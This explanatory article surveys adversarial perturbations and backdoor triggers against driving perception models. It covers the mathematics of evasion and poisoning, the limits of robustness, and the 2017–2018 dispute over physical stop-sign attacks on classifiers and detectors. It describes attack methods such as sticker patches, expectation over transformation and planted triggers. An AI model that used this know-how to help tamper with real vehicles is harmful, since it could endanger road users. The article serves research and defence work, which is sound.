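# Adversarial Perturbations and Backdoor Triggers in Transportation AI

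## How vehicles read the road, and two ways to mislead them

Adversarial perturbations and backdoors are two ways to deliberately make a machine-learning model fail. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, often a small one, chosen to make the model err. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model during training and that stays dormant until a particular feature or event, called the trigger, appears in the input. Both matter in transport because learned models detect the signs, lanes and obstacles that cars react to, and run parts of other transport systems. Researchers most often test these attacks on stop signs, and tracing how a car processes one shows most of what an attacker has to overcome.

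### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

A typical driving system runs perception, planning and control in sequence. Perception turns sensor data into objects, signs, lanes and distances. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control issues the steering, throttle and brake commands. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, points out that each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an error in perception can affect even the brake commands.

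Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph. Its camera produces a stream of images. For each image, a neural network called an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label (such as "stop sign") and a confidence score. Some detectors locate and classify objects in a single pass, which is fast, while others first propose regions and then classify them, which tends to be more accurate. Engineers call the task of finding and identifying signs traffic sign recognition.

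A single image has little effect on what the vehicle does, because a tracker links detections over successive frames. It predicts where the sign will appear next, corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives, and can keep tracking the sign through a few frames in which the detector misses it. Once the sign has a track, the planner can plan a stop, and it must start braking while enough road remains.

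Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs from a range of distances and ran the video through standard detectors. At 30 mph a car needs about 15 m to brake. Between 25 and 20 m from the sign, an attack cut one detector's success from 80.1% of frames to 38.2%. Between 20 and 15 m, however, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames, against 100% for an untouched one. A car at 30 mph covers the last 5 m before it must brake in a little under 0.4 seconds, during which a camera taking 20 frames a second captures about seven. The chance of missing the sign in all seven would be below one in ten million if misses were independent. The real chance must be higher, because neighbouring frames share the same light and angle. Still, a count of missed frames is a poor guide to whether the car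 stops. For the same reason, an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended error, is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts frames, signs or drives.

### The same sign in three kinds of vehicle

Vehicle designs differ greatly in how much they depend on the camera's reading. With a driver-assistance feature, a person remains responsible. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, which the company labels a beta feature, uses the forward cameras and GPS data to slow the car. The manual warns that even the latest maps omit some stop signs, so the feature "relies heavily" on what the cameras detect. If the cameras miss an unmapped sign, the remaining safeguard is an attentive driver.

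A driverless taxi has no such driver, so its makers rely on other sources of information. Waymo, which runs the best-known service, maps an area down to its stop signs before it starts operating there, so the car has to discover only things like temporary stop signs as it drives. The map even shows that crossing traffic has a stop sign (Waymo, 2020). Hiding a permanent sign from the camera should therefore have little effect on such a car, although this is an inference from the company's description of its design, not a test result. The taxi also carries lidar, which measures distance and shape with laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. These probably help more with a hidden obstacle than with a hidden sign, because a sign is distinguished mostly by what is painted on it. Khan and colleagues argue that combining sensors also gives attackers a new target,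 the rule for reconciling them.

Some driving systems use a single network to map images to a path. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network need not produce a box labelled "stop sign", so a tester may have no missed signs to count and must watch the driving instead. This requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next, as on a real road. *AD²* (2026) tests end-to-end driving agents this way, on the grounds that earlier analyses failed to capture how a perturbation spreads through the whole control pipeline.

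Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar, a judgement that also favours its own product. Its own design is partly end-to-end. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers can train the whole model end to end, but the model also produces readable objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks the path before the car follows it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls the usual contrast between Waymo and Tesla greatly exaggerated, citing a Waymo research model that maps raw camera data directly to planned paths. The three designs are best treated as points on a range.

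### Acting during use and acting during training

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of taxonomy AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Adversarial perturbations fall under what NIST calls evasion, in which the attacker changes only the input to a model that is already trained and in use. With a road sign, the attacker needs access to the sign or its surroundings, but not to anything inside the vehicle. In testing, the model handles the ordinary sign well but fails on the altered one.

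A backdoor requires the attacker to act at two stages. During training, the attacker tampers with the data (data poisoning), the training code or the model's parameters. Once the model is in use, the trigger must appear in its input. In the NIST scheme, backdoor attacks are the only kind that require control of both training data and test data. The trigger must also be rare in normal operation, because a common one would degrade the model's everyday performance and reveal the backdoor.

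What a tester sees of a backdoor is, in the ordinary course of things, nothing. The two usual measures, which Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, set out formally, make the reason plain. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, $T(x)$ the same image with the trigger added, and $t$ the label the attacker wants. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x))=t].$$

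Clean accuracy and attack success rate can both be close to 1 in the same model. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so it measures only clean accuracy. A tester who does not know $T$ cannot compute the attack success rate.

Finding a planted backdoor is evidence that somebody interfered with the model or its data, but finding an adversarial example (an input carrying a perturbation) is not. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial examples as widespread across model types, so a tester who searches an undefended model for one should expect to succeed.

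### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its parameters and usually its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic for a car on sale, but they are useful for measuring the worst case. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and plans for it, so testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it is a weak test. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the output, but a real attacker may exceed that limit.

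The practical way to attack a closed commercial system is a transfer attack, in which the attacker develops a perturbation on an available model and hopes it also works on the closed one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used this approach to test production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, because manufacturers keep their models secret and no general method exists for recovering them.

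A hiding attack makes a system miss a real sign or object, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not there. Causing a car to take a stop sign for a speed limit sign does both. In a real car, the two attacks may differ greatly in difficulty. Wang and colleagues found in their commercial tests that production systems commonly store a detected sign until the car has passed it. Against such a system, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when a detection could occur, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once.

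### "Imperceptible" is often the wrong word

Many digital adversarial perturbations are as invisible as popular accounts suggest, because a researcher edits the image file directly and keeps the total change too small for a person to see. Most printed ones are visible. Chi, Msahli and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that printing loses colour, the light changes, and the viewing angle shifts as the car moves. A faint change would not survive these effects, so physical attacks mostly use an adversarial patch, a perturbation confined to one visible area such as a printed sticker. Researchers have worked on making patches resemble stains or other everyday things, so that people who see them have no reason to worry.

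*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks that use light that bystanders do not notice, and patches that work only at night. Backdoor triggers also vary, from a visible sticker to a faint pattern of pixels to a natural feature of the scene.

To use an imperceptible digital perturbation against a moving car, an attacker would generally have to alter the image between the camera and the model, which requires having already broken into the vehicle.

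### Where the boundaries run

When a car drives through a stop sign, the cause may be ordinary model error, interference with a sensor, or a break-in to the car's computers, rather than an adversarial perturbation or a backdoor trigger. Each of these other causes has a borderline case that shows where it differs from the two threats.

Ordinary errors happen without an attacker. Tesla's manual lists a sign behind a tree and a dirty or badly calibrated camera among the reasons its feature may fail, and the NIST taxonomy excludes plain inaccuracy from its scope. A stop sign covered in old stickers is harder to classify. Misreading it is an ordinary error if vandals put the stickers there with no thought of cars, but the result of an attack if somebody chose the same stickers for their effect on a model. The sign looks the same in both cases, so an investigator needs to know how the stickers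 got there. Backdoors are even harder to tell apart from ordinary error. Vassilev and colleagues report a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. For example, a model that has learned from lopsided data to overlook stop signs next to a certain kind of billboard behaves just as it would if someone had planted a backdoor.

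Sensor interference can be classified by whether the sensor recorded the scene properly. A camera photographs a sticker accurately and the model then errs, whereas a camera facing a blinding light records nothing usable, so even a perfect model would fail. Wang and colleagues make this distinction in their commercial study, separating attacks on sensors from attacks on algorithms. Chi and colleagues cover both together because the planner receives a wrong result either way. GhostStripe, one of the light-based attacks in Gupta and Passerone's survey, has features of both because it exploits the way a camera captures an image to produce stripes intended to make a sign classifier err. It counts as an adversarial perturbation under the definition used here, but simple blinding does not.

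Conventional hacking is easier to separate when it doesn't involve a learned model. An intruder who reaches a car's internal network, for example, can send false brake commands whether or not the car uses one. NIST leaves such attacks to traditional cybersecurity, and *Beyond Crash* (2026), a study of camera-based attacks, also puts in-vehicle networks in a separate category. The distinction is less clear when an intruder breaks into a developer's server and alters the training data, because this conventional hack plants a backdoor. Securing the server afterwards does not remove the backdoor from a model that engineers have already trained and shipped.

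### Six kinds of evidence

Evidence about these threats comes from different kinds of studies, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. Wang, Luo and colleagues reviewed the work on making cars fail to detect road objects and found that every earlier study had measured only the detector's errors, although the stated concern was crashes and traffic violations.

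| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why can small changes or hidden triggers work, and what can a proof rule out? | Whether anyone can do it on a road |
| Laboratory experiments | Does this change, or this trigger, make this model err? | What the rest of the driving system does with the error |
| Whole-system tests | Does the vehicle then drive wrongly, in simulation or on a track? | Whether products share the tested design |
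| Tests on products | Does the attack work on a car or camera that people can buy? | Other products and later software |
| Audits of models | Can an examiner find a backdoor in this particular model? | Triggers that the search did not cover |
| The record of public roads | Has it happened, as far as anyone knows? | Attacks that investigators took for ordinary errors |

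## The mathematics of small changes and hidden triggers

An attacker who wants a model to misread a stop sign has a search problem: of all the changes small enough to pass unnoticed, which one does the most damage? Textbooks write it as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

The image $x$ is a list of numbers scaled from 0 to 1, one for each colour of each pixel, and $y$ is its correct label. The model is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the set of parameters it learned in training. The loss $L$ is low when the model puts high confidence in the correct label and high when it doesn't. The change to the image is $\delta$, which has one entry for each number in $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on its size. A developer trains the model by adjusting $\theta$ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $\delta$ to raise it.

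The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input, so a limit of 2/255 lets each input change by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers also use $\ell_0$, which counts the altered inputs regardless of how much each one changed and comes closest to describing a sticker. None of these measures comes from the study of roads, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, call choosing the right set of changes a domain-specific question.

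Any wrong label satisfies the formula, but an attacker may want a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, and would then look for the change that makes that label most likely. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, found that forcing a chosen wrong label required a modestly larger change than causing any error, and that the extra amount shrank as images got larger.

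### A linear model with 3,072 inputs

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes such as cats and trucks. With three colour values per pixel, each image has 3,072 inputs. Suppose a simple model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and classifies the image as a stop sign if the score is positive. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker changes each input by 2/255, or about 0.008.

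To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. All 3,072 contributions then push the same way:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \approx 0.24.$$

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical movement (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

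$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \approx 0.004.$$

The two changes are the same size in both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, but one moves the score about 55 times as far as the other typically does. For a 224 × 224-pixel image, a common size for larger models, the ratio would be about 388.

If a sign has a score of 0.1, a well-chosen change of a single step per input can flip the answer. For a random change of two steps per input to flip it, the effect on the score would have to be 23 standard deviations from its average, which has a probability far below one in $10^{100}$. A tester who tried a billion random changes would see no errors and might conclude that the model was stable. Testing with random noise can reasonably estimate how well a model works with a grainy sensor, but it puts no useful limit on what an attacker can do.

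The square-root relationship can also hold for real networks, which are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that in a space of $d$ dimensions, random noise must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest harmful change to change the model's answer, provided that the boundary between answers does not curve too sharply. Their estimates closely matched measurements on deep networks. They also found that an attacker who can search only a random slice of the space containing 1% of its dimensions needs a change only about ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see.

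Adding random noise during training doesn't help much either. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked networks that read handwritten digits. A standard network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. Networks trained on random noise, limited to the same size as the attack's changes, got 86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst-case changes themselves, cut the figure to 17.9%. However, that test used a quick one-step attack, and an attack with more steps would probably have fooled the network more often.

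### Why trained networks have this weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason as the toy model. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because they are easy to train, so many tiny changes can add up inside them too. As evidence, the researchers showed that changes based on a single calculation of the network's slope at an image, which would give the exact worst case for a linear model, reliably produced errors in deep networks.

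This linear explanation also accounts for transfer. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a change aligned with one model's weights tends to align with another's. When a deep network and a simple near-linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a strongly non-linear classifier.

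Later measurements have weakened the premise that networks behave linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version do not lie in the same linear region of a network, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. A looser version, in which the score follows a roughly straight trend across many small bends, could still hold, because counting the bends does not show how sharp they are. A larger problem is that linearity does not explain why the damaging changes look like meaningless static to people.

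*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for adversarial examples. It defines a feature as any function of the image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an allowed change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training rewards accuracy, so a model learns to use any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people never notice. A sign reader might, for example, come to depend on a slight regularity in how the training cameras rendered red paint.

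In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard model classified it as something else, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the whole dataset looked mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new model on this dataset and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so the features people can see were misleading, and the model still got 43.7% right. The small changes must therefore have contained information about the classes.

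This explains transfer too, since independent models can find the same faint patterns. It does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that another researcher had built adversarial examples that contain no such information. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. The theory also does not describe what happens inside the network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes a mechanism in which networks store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In artificial models, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features became more alike. The predicted patterns also appeared in image classifiers.

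In geometric terms, an adversarial example is a point just across the decision boundary, the surface on which a model's two leading answers tie. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that the boundary looks far away in most random cross-sections of the space, which fits the noise results. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which the boundary was as close as possible to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The distance grew slowly and smoothly over the first 50 directions. An image is therefore near the boundary in many directions, but 50 is a small fraction of the space's 3,072 dimensions, so random noise mostly misses them. Adversarial training moved the boundary away and flattened it, and the training method mattered far more than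 the architecture.

Several theorems also use geometry to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier if the images of each class spread fairly smoothly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption on photographs at several resolutions and found that it fails. As resolution rises, each class occupies an ever smaller fraction of the space, until the theorems no longer guarantee that adversarial examples exist. Attacks still got easier as resolution rose. They consider it an open question whether the data or the networks are the cause.

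A newer proposal attributes the vulnerability to the networks themselves. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently classifies as, for example, a cat. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of a class. A region that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, including those of dogs and trucks. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes withstood attacks better. The estimate deserves some caution because the sampling starts from random noise, which already spreads over all the dimensions. The claim that high dimensionality causes vulnerability also deserves caution, since it rests on a toy model and a correlation.

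These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Boundary measurements show where the weakness is, and non-robust features are a plausible reason why training puts it there. For anyone building a sign reader, the difference matters mainly when choosing a fix. If the weakness comes from faint but genuine information in the data, a model that ignores that information may lose some accuracy.

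### What robustness costs

Tsipras and colleagues built a small example in which this loss is provable. One strong feature matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each barely better than chance. A classifier that averages the weak features can exceed 99% accuracy, because their small effects add up as in the linear model above. But an attacker who can shift each weak feature slightly can reverse them all at once. They proved that a classifier with error $e$ on clean inputs classifies at most a fraction $19e$ of inputs correctly under attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore cannot exceed 19% robust accuracy (the share still right under the worst allowed change). At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

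*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a model's error under attack into mistakes on unaltered inputs and errors on inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie too close to the decision boundary to withstand an attack. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, and the paper's training method lets a developer choose the balance.

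The main objection is that real images may not resemble the example. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of training images with different labels differs by 0.212 in at least one input, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are that far apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is both accurate and robust. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. However, they measured only finite, curated datasets, and they concede that the result does not guarantee perfect performance on all future images.

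The existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that we can train one. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet no learning method does noticeably better than chance under attack. In these problems, a tiny feature reveals the label. The large features also determine it, but through an arbitrary rule that a learner can only memorise case by case. For a training set of a million examples, the construction has about 67 million combinations of large features, so the learner sees at most 1.5% of them. Real photographs are surely less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, which suggests that a milder form of the problem occurs there.

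Whatever its cause, the loss of accuracy on ordinary images is currently large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model got 93.6% of ordinary images right and 75.28% under attack, with changes of up to 8/255 per input. The best undefended model got 99.5% of ordinary images right. Better architectures explain part of that gap, but defended models still trailed undefended ones of the same or a similar design by 7.6 points on average. Smaller changes do less harm but still reduce accuracy. One defended network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) fell from 92.08% on untouched images to 80.44% at 2/255, the limit in the worked example, and to 43.45% at 8/255. Salvatore and colleagues point out that scores under attack are upper bounds, because an untried attack may be stronger.

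A manufacturer might hesitate to use the most robust model because it could make more errors overall than an undefended one. Salvatore and colleagues measured a standard network that got 94.78% of ordinary images right and none under attack. If Bunzel's best undefended model also got none right under attack, the most robust model would make fewer errors overall only if attackers had altered more than about 7% of the images it sees, which no one expects on a road. However, this comparison treats all errors as equal, and an error caused by an attacker at a junction may be far worse than a random one on an empty street.

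### A training loss with a hidden part

With a backdoor, the attacker's problem moves into training. Let $T(x)$ and $t$ again be the triggered image and the attacker's label. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey, expresses attacks as a sum of risks, which in simplified form is

$$\min_\theta\ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]}_{\text{ordinary part}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t)\big]}_{\text{triggered part}}.$$

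Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images, and $\lambda$ sets how much the triggered part counts. The survey adds a third term for how easily someone could notice the tampered examples. If tampered examples are already in the training data, the developer's normal training run minimises both the clean and triggered parts, even if nobody has written down the sum.

Clean accuracy depends only on the ordinary part and constrains the rest very little. Given any good model $f_0$, we can define a second model that outputs $t$ whenever the trigger is present and matches $f_0$ otherwise. The second model's error rate on ordinary images can therefore exceed the first's by at most the probability that the trigger appears by chance in an image whose correct label is not $t$. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves this bound for models that classify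 molecules, but the proof doesn't depend on chemistry.

Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in one image per million. The backdoor then costs at most 0.0001 percentage points of clean accuracy. The chance that a test set of 10,000 independent images contains the trigger at all is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

Even in that lucky case, the tester would see one extra error in 10,000, with nothing to distinguish it from the others. The tester would need about three million images for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once, and even more if they were video frames, because neighbouring frames are not independent.

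That argument assumes the model has room to learn the extra rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) measures this room as memorization capacity, roughly the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a type of model can memorise on top of the correct classifier. In the setting studied, poisoning can plant a backdoor if and only if the capacity for inputs containing the trigger is above zero, and a capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once. Large neural networks presumably have more than enough capacity for such attacks.

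Training on tampered data may not noticeably reduce a model's accuracy. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) examines this in a simplified setting with two ordinary classes and a trigger unrelated to the features that separate them. A little poisoning shifts the model's margins on the two classes by opposite amounts, so overall accuracy stays the same to a first approximation. If the trigger is related to those features, a clean model already reacts to it, so the trigger is closer to an adversarial perturbation.

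*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper on cryptographic backdoors, proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test that only submits inputs and observes outputs. More tests of this kind won't always help, so examiners also look inside models and search for triggers directly.

### What the formulas leave open on a road

The limit $\varepsilon$ describes a faint change spread over a whole image, while a sticker makes a large change to a small area. In the earlier linear model, a patch that covers 2% of the inputs, about 61 of them, and changes each by 0.5 can move the score by about 0.31. That is more than the 0.24 from changing all 3,072 inputs by 2/255. The patch's $\ell_\infty$ size is about 64 times the limit, so a proof of safety at 2/255 does not cover it. One could choose a different set of allowed changes, but no theorem identifies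 the set that matches what people can do to a street sign.

The problem also concerns a single image in which the attacker controls every number. Proving that a harmful change exists for each frame of a drive does not show that one physical object can produce all of those changes. Backdoors avoid part of this difficulty because the attacker can choose the trigger in advance. But Abbasi and colleagues report that while real objects can work well as triggers, their effectiveness still depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality. The one-in-a-million figure is also an assumption. How often a trigger appears by accident depends on what is beside actual roads, and an attacker's estimate could be badly wrong.

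## Laboratory experiments with altered signs, roads and other scenes

In a digital experiment, the researcher edits the image file directly, so the edit reaches the model unchanged, and the sign usually fills the frame. Attacks work well under these conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on four sign classifiers, which name a sign but, unlike detectors, do not have to find it first. The test used 265 images of Chinese road signs that the classifiers had identified correctly before the attack. At its best, the attack made the classifiers misidentify between 80% and 92% of the images.

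The same attack's success rate in digital tests can vary a lot between datasets. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) simulated infrared light on images of stop signs to make classifiers read them as speed limit signs. The best success rate was 98.49% on a US dataset and 76.42% on a German one.

A real attacker can't edit the file. The pattern has to survive a printer, the weather and a moving camera.

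### What a camera does to a pattern

A stop sign 0.76 m (30 inches) wide, seen by a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60° field of view, is about 250 pixels wide at 5 m but only 42 at 30 m. Each pixel at 30 m therefore covers the area that 36 pixels covered at 5 m, and records roughly their average. If the attacker's changes raise and lower pixel values at random from one pixel to the next, averaging 36 of them shrinks the changes to about a sixth of their original size.

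Movement also weakens a perturbation. In the linear model with 3,072 inputs, the attack worked because every change matched the sign of its weight. If the image shifts by one pixel, each change lines up with a neighbouring weight instead. If neighbouring weights were unrelated, the effect on the score would fall from 0.24 to about 0.004, roughly what changes with random signs would produce. Real networks tolerate small shifts, so the attack loses less of its effect, but a perturbation optimized for one photograph can still fail on the next.

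The standard remedy is called Expectation over Transformation. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as optimising for a range of angles, distances and conditions "rather than a single perfect setup". In the notation used earlier, with $V$ standing for a randomly chosen viewing condition, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{V}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(V(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

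A change's score is its average harm across viewing conditions, so one that does moderate harm from everywhere scores better than one that does enormous harm from one spot and none from anywhere else. Fine detail that disappears at a distance adds little to the score, so the search tends towards coarse, strong patterns, which people can see. The average covers only the conditions that the researcher thought to include.

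### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits Kurakin and colleagues with first showing, in 2016, that adversarial images could work in the real world. They photographed printed images, varying the distance and angle only slightly. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues asked in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* whether the effect would last as a car approached.

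In one experiment, researchers altered photographs of stop signs by three methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the prints were small, the researchers considered these distances equivalent to viewing a real sign from a few metres. They then ran YOLO, a popular one-pass detector, on the photographs. With the method that worked best up close, YOLO detected the altered signs 45% as often as the ordinary ones at 0.5 m, and 96% as often at 1.5 m. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise gave similar results for altered and ordinary prints.

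The experiment's main weakness was that none of the three methods averaged over viewing conditions. YOLO also found only 28% of the ordinary printed signs at 1.5 m, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. When one of the methods was aimed at a classifier instead of the detector, YOLO found the resulting signs 70% as often as ordinary ones at 0.5 m but only 23% as often at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues attributed this drop to coarser patterns.

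In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used real photographs from many positions, combined with simulated changes, to design posters and stickers that they tested on two sign classifiers. They photographed each altered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 m away and up to 60° off centre. The first classifier, LISA-CNN, classified the poster as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 photographs. One sticker design caused the same error in 10 photographs and another in all 15. A sticker attack on the second classifier succeeded in 12 of 15.

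The researchers also filmed the signs from a car that started about 76 m away and approached at up to 20 mph, and they classified every tenth frame. The sticker attacks succeeded in 84.8% of frames against LISA-CNN and 87.5% against the other classifier. LISA-CNN classified an ordinary stop sign correctly in every frame of the same kind of drive, so the stickers must have caused the errors.

Fifteen photographs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if they were independent, 12 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%. But the effect itself is well supported. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) repeated the sticker attack on LISA-CNN with newly photographed signs. The attack produced the intended wrong answer in 95.6% of the images and some wrong answer in all of them.

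The more serious limitation was that Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand before classifying it. When they repeated the test with partly random crops, the rate of intended misreadings dropped to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for the other classifier, though the two still gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on the other group's images and videos. Both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a region-proposal detector, found every altered sign in the published images and did about as well on the altered signs in the videos as on real ones.

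Lu and colleagues argued that fooling a detector is a different problem from fooling a classifier. A classifier receives a tight crop resized to a standard 32 × 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector has to draw its own box, usually places it slightly off, and may also use the surroundings, so a pattern would have to work despite all of these variations. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

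In December 2017, Eykholt's team published *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, with a video in which YOLO v2 recognised a stop sign with stickers on it only when the camera was close. According to the note, this would probably be too late to brake.

Three of the four sceptics succeeded in the same month. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) found that a tiny change could hide a stop sign in a single photograph, but hiding it throughout the camera's approach required drastic changes to the sign. One of their milder patterns worked far better digitally than physically. When they pasted it into video frames, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 1 of 110. When they printed it and filmed it, the detector found the sign in 121 of 185 frames, or 65%. It found an ordinary sign nearby in 58%, but that sign was smaller, so the comparison is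 rough. Only their most extreme pattern had a clear physical effect, with the detector finding the altered sign in 37% of frames and the ordinary sign in 74%.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) reports the fullest measurements. The team filmed altered stop signs from 9 m away until the sign left the picture. Their first attempts had failed whenever the sign moved to a different part of the image, so they also averaged over changes in position and rotation when designing the alterations. YOLO v2 then missed the sign in about 85% of frames indoors, with either a poster or stickers. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers.

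Both groups were right about what they had tested. The attacks that Lu and colleagues tried in July failed against a moving detector because nobody had designed them for changing views. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues fooled classifiers from many positions, but did not fool detectors until the team redesigned them. The July title was too broad for an experiment with three methods, but the "(currently)" in the October title was accurate.

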